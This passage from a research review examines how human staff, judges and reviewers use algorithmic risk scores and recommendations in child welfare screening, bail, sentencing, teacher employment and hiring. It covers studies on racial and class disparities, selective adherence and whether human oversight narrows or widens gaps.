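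By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. Their conclusion is sensible, and it weakens the county's argument that the tool's accuracy might make it unethical not to use it. The finding that accuracy differed less between Black and white children for staff with the tool (5.8 points) than for the tool alone (13.6 points) held after the correction.

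Even with perfect data, the measure would have serious problems. As in bail cases, some outcomes are missing, and an investigation can itself lead to foster care or prevent a second report. Staff also told the researchers that they were trying to work out whether the child was safe now, rather than whether a new report or foster care would follow, so they asked whether there was food in the house or whether a caregiver was on drugs. A new report might come from a feuding ex-partner, and a teenager might enter foster care after a conflict with a parent that involved no abuse.

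### Before and after the tool

Rittenhouse and colleagues tested whether the tool changed what staff did by comparing the racial gap in investigations before and after August 2016, using 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three authors, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan, built the tool under contract with the county and still work with it, which the paper discloses.

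Before the county adopted the tool, it investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children but no Black children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. Among reports with the same risk score and similar recorded characteristics, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1. The researchers also calculated scores for the earlier reports so they could compare similar families in both periods.

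Most of the change came from reports with scores of 18 to 20, which the tool usually sends to investigation by default. The racial gap among these reports fell by 6.0 points from 9.2. Staff also became more likely to investigate high-scoring reports in general. This pattern is good evidence that the default mattered, because another reform could explain it only if that reform also narrowed the gap mostly at the highest scores. The result still depends on the assumption that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same, and the quarterly figures are noisy. Across all scores, the gap fell sharply in the year the tool came into use and then partly returned, but the reduction lasted at the highest scores.

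The effect on children's removal from their homes is less certain. Before the tool, a report involving a Black child was 3.7 points more likely to lead to a removal within three months. A simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the tool reduced this gap by 1.9 points. A difference-in-differences comparison with abuse reports, all of which the county investigated in both periods, gives an estimate of 1.7 points. The margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the estimate falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

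An earlier draft of the paper (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) reported a 3-point reduction, but only among families the county had investigated. The tool changes which families are investigated, so the published version's result, which uses all discretionary reports, is easier to interpret.

Investigators never saw the score, so the tool could have affected removals only by changing which families they visited. The paper's error rates suggest that the tool led staff to investigate more white children at high risk of removal. An error here means that staff declined to investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. These errors fell from 1.50 to 1.17 percent of reports involving white children, and from 3.02 to 2.70 percent of those involving Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups, falling by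 18 percent. Among abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, such investigations became more common.

Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the tool reduced disparities and improved welfare for both races. The evidence is stronger for the reduction in disparities than for the improvement in welfare. The error rates come from a before-and-after comparison. The same agency and the courts also decide which children enter foster care, so placement is an imperfect measure of whether a child was in danger. At the highest scores, investigations that did not lead to foster care became more common. Whether that was harmful depends on whether those families got useful help.

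### How both findings can hold

A tool's advice can be more unequal than the decisions staff make on their own and still make those decisions more equal. Suppose, as an invented example, that the hotline receives 100 reports about Black children and 100 about white children, and that 50 of the reports about Black children and 30 of those about white children have high scores. Without the tool, staff investigate 80 percent of the high-scoring reports about Black children but only 60 percent of those about white children. They investigate 30 percent of lower-scoring reports for both groups. The tool then makes investigation the default for high scores, and staff start investigating 80 percent of high-scoring reports about white children as well.

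| Reports investigated, out of 100 | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 55 | 39 | 16 |
| Staff with the tool | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Tool alone, high scores only | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The gap is 16 points when staff decide alone, 10 when they use the tool, and 20 for the tool alone. The first two rows are the relevant comparison for deciding whether to adopt the tool, and the last two for deciding whether to remove human discretion. The gap narrows from 16 to 10 only because the county investigates more white families, and no Black family avoids an investigation as a result. Whether this is progress depends on whether the extra investigations help the children in those families.

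The real studies disagree on how much the tool narrowed the gap in staff decisions. The gap fell by 0.7 points in Stapleton and colleagues, compared with 3.3 in Rittenhouse and colleagues. Stapleton and colleagues counted children and used 19 months of data from before the tool, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports and used data going back to 2010. The evidence that staff narrowed the tool's gap is therefore firmer than the evidence on how much the tool narrowed the staff's gap.

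### When the score was wrong

A technical fault in Allegheny provides another way to study overrides. Until February 2019, the system sometimes miscalculated the tool's inputs, often replacing part of a family's history with a zero. When this happened, the displayed score tended to be too low. Staff did not know about the fault but could read the correct history in the county's databases.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with the ones the tool should have produced. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after it was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Their tendency to depart from the tool more often when it was wrong is stronger evidence of useful discretion than a low adherence rate would be.

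Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, then asked whether experienced staff were better at compensating for wrong scores. They defined senior workers as those who had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and 300 afterwards. Given the same score and similar family circumstances, senior workers were more likely than newer ones to investigate, and their decisions matched the tool's scores less closely. But the researchers found no evidence that experience made workers better at compensating for the tool's errors. If experienced staff leave, the hotline's adherence rate could rise even if nobody changes how they use the tool.

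The same study shows how a fault in the tool can look like bias among staff. At most scores, staff investigated reports involving Black children more often than those involving white children. Cheng and Chouldechova attribute this gap to differences in exposure to the fault and in other features of the reports. Suppose the tool gives two families a score of 10, but one would have scored 16 if the system had not dropped several earlier reports. A worker who reads the full file has good reason to treat them differently. If the fault affects one race more often, an auditor who relies on the displayed score will find a racial gap in adherence even when staff respond to the same facts in the same way. Cheng and Chouldechova also found no sign that racial differences in decisions varied with staff experience.

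### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies all depend on comparing different periods or simulating decisions. In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. Vaithianathan and colleagues developed that tool too, though she is not an author of the study. Like the Allegheny tool, it gives scores from 1 to 20 and predicts removal from home within two years, but it has no default. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and could consult the score if they wished.

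From November 2020 to March 2022, the county randomly made scores available for some households and not others. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which exist whether or not the agency investigated a family. They combined six types of visit, including those for injuries, avoidable emergencies and drug exposure, into one index. Access to the tool lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than other children. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent, from 0.17 per child to about 0.13, though this result on its own was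 only marginally significant.

With or without the tool, staff investigated about 30 percent of children, and having it did not shift their investigations towards children with high scores. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among the children they did not investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when staff had the tool, a difference that was again marginally significant. This comparison is informative because random assignment gave the two groups of families the same average risk at the start, and the agency investigated none of the children being compared.

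One possible reason comes from the discussion notes, which show that teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of a family's history left more time to think about the current allegation, which the tool had no information about. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used verbatim transcripts of such discussions and found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. An adherence rate would not capture much of this, since the tool may change what staff talk about without making them follow it.

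### Effects by group in Colorado

Without the tool, staff investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was 60 points. The tool roughly eliminated the gap among these lower-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. This is the trial's clearest result on race, but only 170 children in the sample were Black, and splitting them by score and by access to the tool left as few as 23 in a group. Across all Black children, access to the tool lowered the investigation rate by 13 points, though this estimate is imprecise.

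Harm appeared to fall most for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, all of whom had higher levels of harm without the tool. The estimated reductions in these disparities range from 50 to 80 percent, but none is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, but that result was caused by a software problem. The trial gives reasonable evidence that the tool reduced harm overall, but only suggestive evidence that it reduced differences between groups.

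### Would the Colorado tool have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, partly because state law would not allow it. Staff must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. They cannot investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe maltreatment. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated the tool's decisions by treating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores as investigated. Staff investigated the same share, so this comparison avoids the difference in strictness that complicates the Allegheny one.

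Gaps in investigation rates by race, ethnicity, gender and income were all smaller when staff used the tool than they would have been under the tool alone, though some of the estimates are imprecise. Using the tool alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff decisions made without it. As in Allegheny, a tool that relies on past contact with agencies would have directed more investigations at some groups, while staff treated the groups more evenly.

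To compare harm, the researchers started with children whose cases staff had handled without the tool, and simulated the tool's decisions. When the two decisions matched, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. When only staff chose to investigate, the researchers assumed that leaving the family alone would have done no harm. When only the tool's decision was to investigate, the researchers reduced the child's recorded harm by an assumed benefit of investigation, and repeated the calculation with different values for that benefit.

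The second assumption favours the tool, since some of those investigations probably protected children. Even so, staff with the tool did slightly better than the tool alone under realistic assumptions, although the difference was not statistically significant. This test alone therefore cannot establish the paper's claim that the combination would outperform automation, but it does show that even generous assumptions gave the tool no clear advantage.

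The researchers also considered a default like Allegheny's. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff without the tool did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring investigation might have helped some of them. Among those whom staff with the tool did not investigate, it was only 0.1 above average, which suggests that staff with the tool were already finding most of the children such a rule would have caught. This difference is only marginally significant, and the trial did not test a default directly. In Allegheny, by contrast, most of the reduction in the racial gap came from scores where a default usually applied.

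## Experiments that change only the person's group

In court and child welfare records, two people with the same score may still differ in ways that nobody recorded. A vignette experiment avoids this problem by using invented cases. Researchers write a short description of a defendant, teacher or job applicant, make two versions that differ only in a name or photograph, and give each participant one version at random. The evidence and the advice are the same in both versions, so if participants follow the advice more often in one, the difference is due to either the name or photograph or chance.

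### Why some participants should get no advice

As in the Dane County trial, some participants have to decide without advice, so that researchers can measure what the advice changed. Others should receive the same advice from a human expert, because people might follow human advice just as unevenly. In this invented example, participants decide whether to end a teacher's contract, and the advice predicts that the teacher will perform badly.

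| Share who end the contract | Majority name | Minority name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 6% | 10% | 4 points |
| Advice from an algorithm | 12% | 16% | 4 points |
| Advice from a human expert | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

Participants followed the algorithm's advice 4 percentage points more often for the minority teacher, but they would have ended that teacher's contract 4 points more often without any advice. The algorithm raised the rate of ending contracts by 6 points for both teachers, so it influenced both decisions equally. The human expert's advice raised the rate by 6 points for one teacher and 10 for the other.

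Results from the group without advice can also contradict what researchers expect. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* describes a German hiring experiment from 2022 in which participants without recommendations already chose many minority candidates, and those who received recommendations tended to choose fewer.

A complete experiment would also vary the advice, because one with only low scores cannot distinguish selective adherence from general harshness towards the minority group.

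### The Dutch teacher experiments

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for selective adherence. Participants made employment decisions about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of how well each teacher would perform. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and it conflicted with other evidence about the teacher.

The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested for automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines. Participants followed the algorithm against the evidence no more often than they followed the expert, and the two later experiments found the same.

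The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied whether the teacher with the low score had a Dutch or a Moroccan-Dutch background. Moroccan-Dutch people are a minority that faces negative stereotypes in the Netherlands.

| Low-score advice followed | Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Dutch teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice from the algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% | 1.0 point |
| Advice from the human expert | 12.9% | 6.2% | 6.7 points |
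| Both combined | 12.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 points |

The main evidence for selective adherence is the combined result, in which the odds of following the advice were 1.5 times as high for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher (one-sided p = .042). A one-sided test counts only differences in the predicted direction. Using one is defensible here because the researchers registered the study before running it, but the usual two-sided test would give a p-value of about .08.

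Most of the gap came from participants who received the human expert's advice. If the four groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about 6 points for the algorithm's gap and 5 for the expert's. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people follow a human expert's low score more readily when the teacher belongs to a minority. It found almost no difference for algorithmic advice, although the data are also compatible with a gap of up to 7 points.

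The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm made people fairer. The two gaps differ by 5.7 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no significant difference between the two kinds of advice. Because everyone received advice from either the algorithm or a human expert, some or all of the 3.7 points could reflect a greater willingness to dismiss Moroccan-Dutch teachers in general.

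### Civil servants after the benefits scandal

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who are closer than the general public to the people who use such tools at work. In a reversal of the earlier result, the civil servants followed low-score advice less often when the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch.

The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal. Over several years, the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud and ordered them to repay large sums, sometimes because of small errors in their paperwork. An algorithm helped select applications for staff to check, and it treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to biased algorithms.

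This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result, and the experiment cannot test it because it had no comparable sample of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants also differ from the public in their training and the rules they work under, so they might have given the same answers without the scandal. Or they might have answered more carefully than they would act at work, knowing how a decision against a minority teacher would look.

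The scandal itself, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also regard as an illustration of their theory, better illustrates a biased tool. The algorithm used nationality as an input, so families without Dutch nationality would have faced more checks even if staff had treated every flagged application alike. Showing selective adherence would require comparing how staff handled Dutch and non-Dutch families whom the algorithm had rated equally risky.

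The original evidence on selective adherence is one modest positive result, mostly about human advice, and one larger study that found the opposite. This is a reason to look for the pattern in real decisions, but not to assume it is there.

### Later tests

In the German experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024), 260 participants reviewed a simulated algorithm's scores for eight applicants for each of two jobs and could change any score. Most participants had no experience in human resources. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored Turkish applicants 10 points lower than equally qualified German applicants. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes towards Turkish people. If selective adherence occurs, people with more negative attitudes should leave the biased scores unchanged more often.

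The researchers correlated three measures of attitude with how much participants changed the scores for each of two jobs. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant. In the round for a manager's job, participants with warmer feelings towards Turkish people relied on the scores slightly less (a correlation of 0.156 in size, which accounts for about 2 percent of the variation). Negative feelings and prejudice against Turkish managers made no detectable difference. Six independent tests would produce at least one significant result by luck about a quarter of the time.

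The test also didn't separate different kinds of changes. The researchers added up the size of every change a participant made, for any applicant and in either direction, so raising a German applicant's score by 10 points counted the same as removing the 10-point penalty from a Turkish applicant. The result adds little support for selective adherence, but a better measure might have provided more.

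Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe a direct repeat of the earlier Dutch design in *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?* They randomly make some participants accountable for their decisions in advance, on the theory that people who expect to justify a choice will rely less on stereotypes. This could help with the puzzle of the civil servants, because the experiment deliberately creates one form of caution, so researchers don't have to infer it from the news.

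### Judges sentencing poor and affluent defendants

In a vignette experiment on class, *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020), 340 judges with sentencing experience read about a man convicted of a drug offence and chose between probation, jail and prison. The poorer defendant was a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school, and the more affluent one was a computer technician with a degree. The researchers randomised which defendant each judge read about and whether the file included a risk assessment, which was the same for both men. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* gives the results.

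| Probability of jail or prison | Poorer defendant | More affluent defendant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% | −13.7 points |
| With the risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% | +16.8 points |

The same assessment made judges about 15 points harsher towards the poorer defendant and 15 points more lenient towards the richer one. These changes are relative to judges who received no assessment, so they show a difference in the influence of the advice and not just in how judges treat poor people. Judges without the assessment favoured the poorer defendant.

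Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by pointing out that a sentence is meant both to punish a past crime and to prevent future ones. Poverty may make a defendant seem less to blame for the past crime but more likely to commit another. Without a risk assessment, judges may think mainly about blame. The assessment shifts their attention to future crime, so poverty counts against the defendant.

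Only about 85 of the 340 judges read each version. The gap shifted by 30.5 points in total, with a margin of error of roughly 21, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true effect could be a third of the estimate. The researchers had also tentatively predicted that the risk assessment would affect both defendants alike. Because the result was unexpected and comes from a single experiment, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

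Class is also harder to isolate than ethnicity. To make one defendant poorer, the researchers changed his education and occupation, and some risk tools use facts like education to predict reoffending. A judge who considered the labourer a higher risk may have been counting again a fact that a tool might already have included, rather than reacting to poverty itself. The effect on the defendant is the same, but a court could address double-counting by telling judges which facts the score covers.

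Skeem and colleagues chose a case that could reasonably end in either probation or prison, because a defendant's background is most likely to matter when the law leaves the choice open. They warn that the experiment may overestimate the effect in real courtrooms, where judges have fuller files and meet the defendant.

### Laypeople judging real defendants

Green and Chen's experiments used the profiles of real defendants, including their race. The experiments randomised whether participants saw a risk score but did not randomise the defendant's race, so they were not strictly vignette experiments. Participants were American laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

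In *Disparate Interactions*, the first of these studies, 554 people each estimated the chance that 25 defendants would miss court or be rearrested if released. They earned more for accurate estimates. To measure the score's influence, Green and Chen compared three numbers for each defendant: the average estimate from people who did not see the score (c), the average from people who did (t), and the score itself (r). The influence is

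(t − c) ÷ (r − c).

If people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 40 percent, the score is 60 percent, and people who see it estimate 52 percent, the influence is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6. A value of 0 means participants ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of scores above the unaided estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
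| Influence of scores below the unaided estimate | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |
| Participant's estimate higher than the score | 30.0% | 22.0% |
| Participant's estimate equal to the score | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Participant's estimate lower than the score | 29.2% | 37.2% |

Participants matched the score equally often for both races, so a simple adherence rate would have shown no gap. However, the direction of their deviations from the score differed by race, and a score above their unaided estimate raised that estimate slightly more for Black defendants, by an average of 7.5 percentage points compared with 6.3 for white defendants. This 1.2-point difference was not statistically significant on its own.

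The profiles came from real cases, so Black and white defendants also differed in their criminal records. When Green and Chen accounted for these records and other characteristics, race no longer significantly predicted departures from the score. Participants were adding risk for prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the score had already counted, and Black defendants had more of them. Race still predicted how strongly a high score raised participants' estimates, and only this second problem looks like a response to race itself.

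The uneven influence appeared again in a second experiment. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 1,156 people to assess 40 defendants each and tested five ways of presenting the score. In all five, high scores influenced estimates more for Black defendants than for white defendants, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The gap was smallest when participants made their own estimate before seeing the score. When they just saw the score beside the profile, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants.

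That gap of 0.38 is much larger than the 0.14 in the first experiment, although the task was nearly the same. This may be because the formula divides by the distance between the score and the unaided estimate, which can be as small as 5 percentage points, so small changes in people's answers can change the measure a lot. The effect went in the same direction in both experiments, but they give little idea of its size. The groups' records again differed sharply, with half of the Black defendants in the sample having a prior conviction, compared with a quarter of the white defendants.

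### A disparity that a change of name would miss

Estimating risk is only part of a judge's job, so a third experiment also studied decisions. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, recruited 2,140 people, of whom 1,040 worked on bail cases and the rest on home improvement loans. The researchers randomised whether participants saw a risk score. They also randomised whether participants estimated risk or chose to release or detain, because doing both might have made everyone think about risk.

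A score may change how risky a defendant seems, or how much risk matters to the decision. This second step separates the two effects, which Skeem's experiment could not do. Green and Chen used the average estimate from one set of participants to approximate the risk that the others perceived, then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk.

The score strengthened the effect of perceived risk on detention decisions. Each 10-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score lowered the chance of detention by about 6 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent and raised it by about 9 percentage points for one with a perceived risk of 60 percent.

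Participants with the score detained fewer people of both races, but the average detention rate fell more for white defendants (from 38.7 to 35.9 percent) than for Black defendants (from 47.7 to 45.5 percent). By those averages, the racial gap grew from 9.0 to 9.6 points. Green and Chen also report an overall gap that grew from 8.8 to 10.4 points. In simulations, the greater weight on risk alone added 1.9 points to the gap.

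The mechanism is more informative than these rather small figures. The model behind the simulations applies one rule to everyone, so two defendants with the same perceived risk have the same chance of detention whatever their race. The gap grows because participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, and the score made participants react more strongly to risk. If participants reacted this way in a vignette experiment that changed only the defendant's name, the experiment might find no uneven response, but the combined system would still produce a wider racial gap among real defendants.

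### Weighing invented cases against real records

Comparing the influence of advice on two groups takes a very large sample. If people follow a piece of advice about 10 percent of the time, researchers need about 1,800 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two names. For the same chance of detecting a 4-point difference between the gap with an algorithm and the gap with a human expert, they need about 7,000, because the margin of error doubles and the required sample therefore quadruples. All of the Dutch experiments were much smaller than that, so their failure to find a difference between algorithmic and human advice is weak evidence that the two work alike.

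Participants may also give answers that make them look good, a tendency called social desirability, and a larger sample would not solve this problem. Giving each participant only one version of a case helps, because nobody can compare the two names, but an unfamiliar name in a study about fairness may still hint at what is being tested. Social desirability probably makes vignette experiments understate discrimination. Brief descriptions may make them overstate it, because a participant with few facts has little to rely on except a stereotype. Because these errors run in opposite directions and researchers don't know the size of either, no general correction is possible.

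Green and Chen defend experiments with laypeople because judges show many of the same biases, and because a cheap experiment can find problems before a tool affects anyone. That is a good reason to run such experiments early, but it does not show that their estimates apply to courts. Judges have more experience than laypeople and more information about each case. They may also be less willing to take a tool's advice, since fewer than 10 percent of judges in one survey thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could. On the other hand, participants only read the word "Black" or "white" in a profile, whereas a judge often sees the defendant, so race could matter more in a courtroom.

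The New York data recorded working judges' decisions, but nobody could tell whether the racial gap that remained after adjustment reflected race or facts missing from the file. A vignette experiment can answer that question for an invented case. Kentucky's disparity came mostly from differences between judges. Such an experiment cannot reproduce that kind of disparity because it assigns names at random, which gives every judge the same mix of defendants.

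Researchers can avoid hypothetical cases by randomising the advice in real ones, as the Dane County trial did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* did something similar in selective college admissions, varying whether the reader saw a more or less favourable prediction in a sample of 19,545. This kind of experiment can measure whether advice influences real decisions more for one group than another. But the applicants or defendants in the two groups still differ in other ways, so showing that group membership itself is the reason requires an experiment that varies the name.

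## Biased and corrected recommendations in hiring and lending

A recruiter can add bias to fair advice, pass on bias that the advice already contains, or do both. An experiment that changes only the applicant's name cannot distinguish these, so an evaluator also has to vary whether the tool's advice is biased or corrected. Testing both kinds of advice on reviewers who share the bias and reviewers who do not gives four cases.

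### What each case predicts

Suppose reviewers see many pairs of applicants, each with a man and a woman who are equally qualified. Without advice, reviewers with no gender preference choose the man in 50 percent of pairs, and reviewers who prefer men choose him in 60 percent. A corrected tool recommends the man in half of the pairs, while a biased tool recommends him in 80 percent. Reviewers adopt the advice in 40 percent of pairs and otherwise choose as they would have done alone. If the tool recommends the man in a share r of pairs, and a reviewer would choose him in a share u without advice, he wins in

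0.4r + 0.6u

of pairs. The table shows the selection gap, which is the percentage of pairs the man wins minus the percentage the woman wins. The last row describes reviewers who follow advice selectively, adopting 60 percent of recommendations for the man but only 20 percent of those for the woman.

| Selection gap in favour of men | No advice | Corrected advice | Biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
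| No preference | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Prefer men, follow advice evenly | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| Prefer men, follow advice selectively | 20 | 32 | 54 |

Biased advice creates a 24-point gap even when reviewers have no preference. These reviewers adopt every recommendation at the same rate, so the gap does not come from selective adherence. When reviewers prefer men, corrected advice narrows the gap from 20 points to 12 if they follow it evenly, but widens it to 32 if they follow it selectively.

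Adherence rates alone can suggest selective adherence where there is none. Reviewers who prefer men but adopt advice evenly still agree with 76 percent of recommendations for the man and 64 percent of those for the woman, because they would often have chosen the man anyway. It is more informative to compare how often reviewers with and without the preference choose the man. If the gap between them is wider with advice than without it, the advice is amplifying the preference. The gap is 10 percentage points without advice. With corrected advice, it shrinks to 6 points under even adherence and grows to 16 under selective adherence.

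### The Joint Research Centre experiment

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment that makes this comparison. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as job and loan applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a measure of work performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay.

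The researchers used the results to train separate models for hiring and lending. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. Both generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which reduced the measured accuracy of the hiring model from 91 to about 85 percent.

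In 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers gave 460 of them no advice, 474 the fair tool and 477 the generic tool. Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics they preferred and how much each one mattered. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told people with the generic tool that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

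Despite this warning, the professionals followed the fair tool no more than the discriminatory one, and they followed neither closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was 2 points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice nevertheless changed who was successful. Without it, the professionals favoured women over men with the same education, income and other recorded characteristics. The fair tool removed this bias, and the generic tool reversed it. The professionals' own bias was therefore, on average, the opposite of the generic tool's, a case that the table above leaves out. If reviewers in the invented example chose the woman in 60 percent of pairs without advice, biased advice would turn a 20-point gap in favour of women into a 12-point gap in favour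 of men.

The fair tool, which ignored both gender and nationality, did not reduce bias by nationality. Without advice, the professionals favoured German applicants on average, although Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. The generic tool shifted choices against Italians. The fair tool's results may have differed for gender and nationality because the professionals considered nationality more important and so had stronger preferences about it.

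These comparisons hold an applicant's other characteristics constant. If men in the applicant pool earned more than women, a tool that favoured high incomes would recommend men more often, even without using gender. The fair tool therefore reduced one kind of gender bias in the experiment, but men and women might still have unequal overall chances of selection.

Professionals who said they preferred men were more likely to choose men, and the same was true of nationality. But these preferences affected choices by about the same amount whether people had the fair tool, the generic tool or no advice, which is the most important result for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues had been concerned that prejudiced reviewers might use a fair recommendation as a baseline and adjust it more precisely towards the group they preferred. They found no sign of this, which limits the claim that advice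 amplifies prejudice.

They also write in their conclusion that people followed the generic tool more often when its preferences matched their own. This can happen without amplification, because people with a preference will agree more often with a tool that shares it, even if the tool influences everyone equally.

The result does not completely rule out selective adherence, however. Replacing some of a reviewer's own choices with corrected advice should weaken the effect of the reviewer's preference, but selective adherence could cancel out that reduction. If the invented reviewers who prefer men adopted 48 percent of recommendations for the man and 32 percent of those for the woman, they would choose the man in 60 percent of pairs, the same share as without advice. The experiment is therefore good evidence against strong amplification, but weaker evidence that people follow advice evenly.

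The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. As for the second, reviewers' own preferences did influence their decisions, but just as much when they worked without a tool.

### Why correcting scores is not the same as noticing bias

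The professionals knew which kind of tool they had, but participants in the German experiment *Michael is better than Mehmet* were not told about the 10-point penalty for Turkish applicants. When the researchers later asked the 130 people who had seen the biased scores whether the algorithm had favoured Germans, 54 said yes and 76 (58 percent) said no.

Some of the 54 may have guessed, since 15 of the 130 people who saw unbiased scores also said that the algorithm had favoured Germans. Exposure to the bias raised the share who said this from 12 to 42 percent. The question may also have encouraged people to say yes, because it named the favoured group.

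Although most people missed the bias, they relied less on the biased scores. They changed the scores by an average of 11.8 points, compared with 9.5 among people who saw unbiased scores. They were also unhappy with the algorithm's final shortlist in 60 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent. People can correct individual scores that don't seem to fit an applicant's qualifications without realising that the errors all disadvantage the same group.

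Those corrections removed only part of the bias. The average changes to the matched applicants' scores imply that German applicants finished about 4 points ahead of Turkish applicants in the biased version. In the unbiased version, participants' changes put Turkish applicants nearly 2 points ahead. Comparing the two versions shows that almost 6 points of the original 10-point penalty remained after human review. Among people who saw the biased scores, those who made larger changes were no more likely to report bias, so an employer cannot assume that a reviewer who makes large changes has recognized the tool's bias.

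Participants with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report a bias in favour of Germans, though the correlation was small (0.18). This would fit selective adherence, since people might overlook an error that matches their views. But the correlation was calculated across all 260 participants, half of whom saw scores without that bias. A test of whether prejudice makes people miss bias should compare only those who saw the biased scores.

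### When people follow bias in either direction

In a US study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested whether people follow biased advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They asked 528 adults to screen résumés for jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status and half were low-status, based mainly on pay. Each task included two white candidates and two Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates with similar qualifications, plus one clearly unqualified candidate. All the candidates were men.

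Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white, or one white and two non-white. The researchers discarded tasks in which participants chose the unqualified candidate. They also removed some because of an error in the recommendations, which left 1,526 tasks.

Each participant completed one task without advice, then one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations. The moderate bias towards white candidates was based on how often three language models had preferred them in a simulation. The moderate bias towards non-white candidates was equally strong. Severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows how often the recommendations favoured white candidates and how often participants chose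 more white than non-white candidates.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: choices | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderately favours non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
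| Severely favours non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

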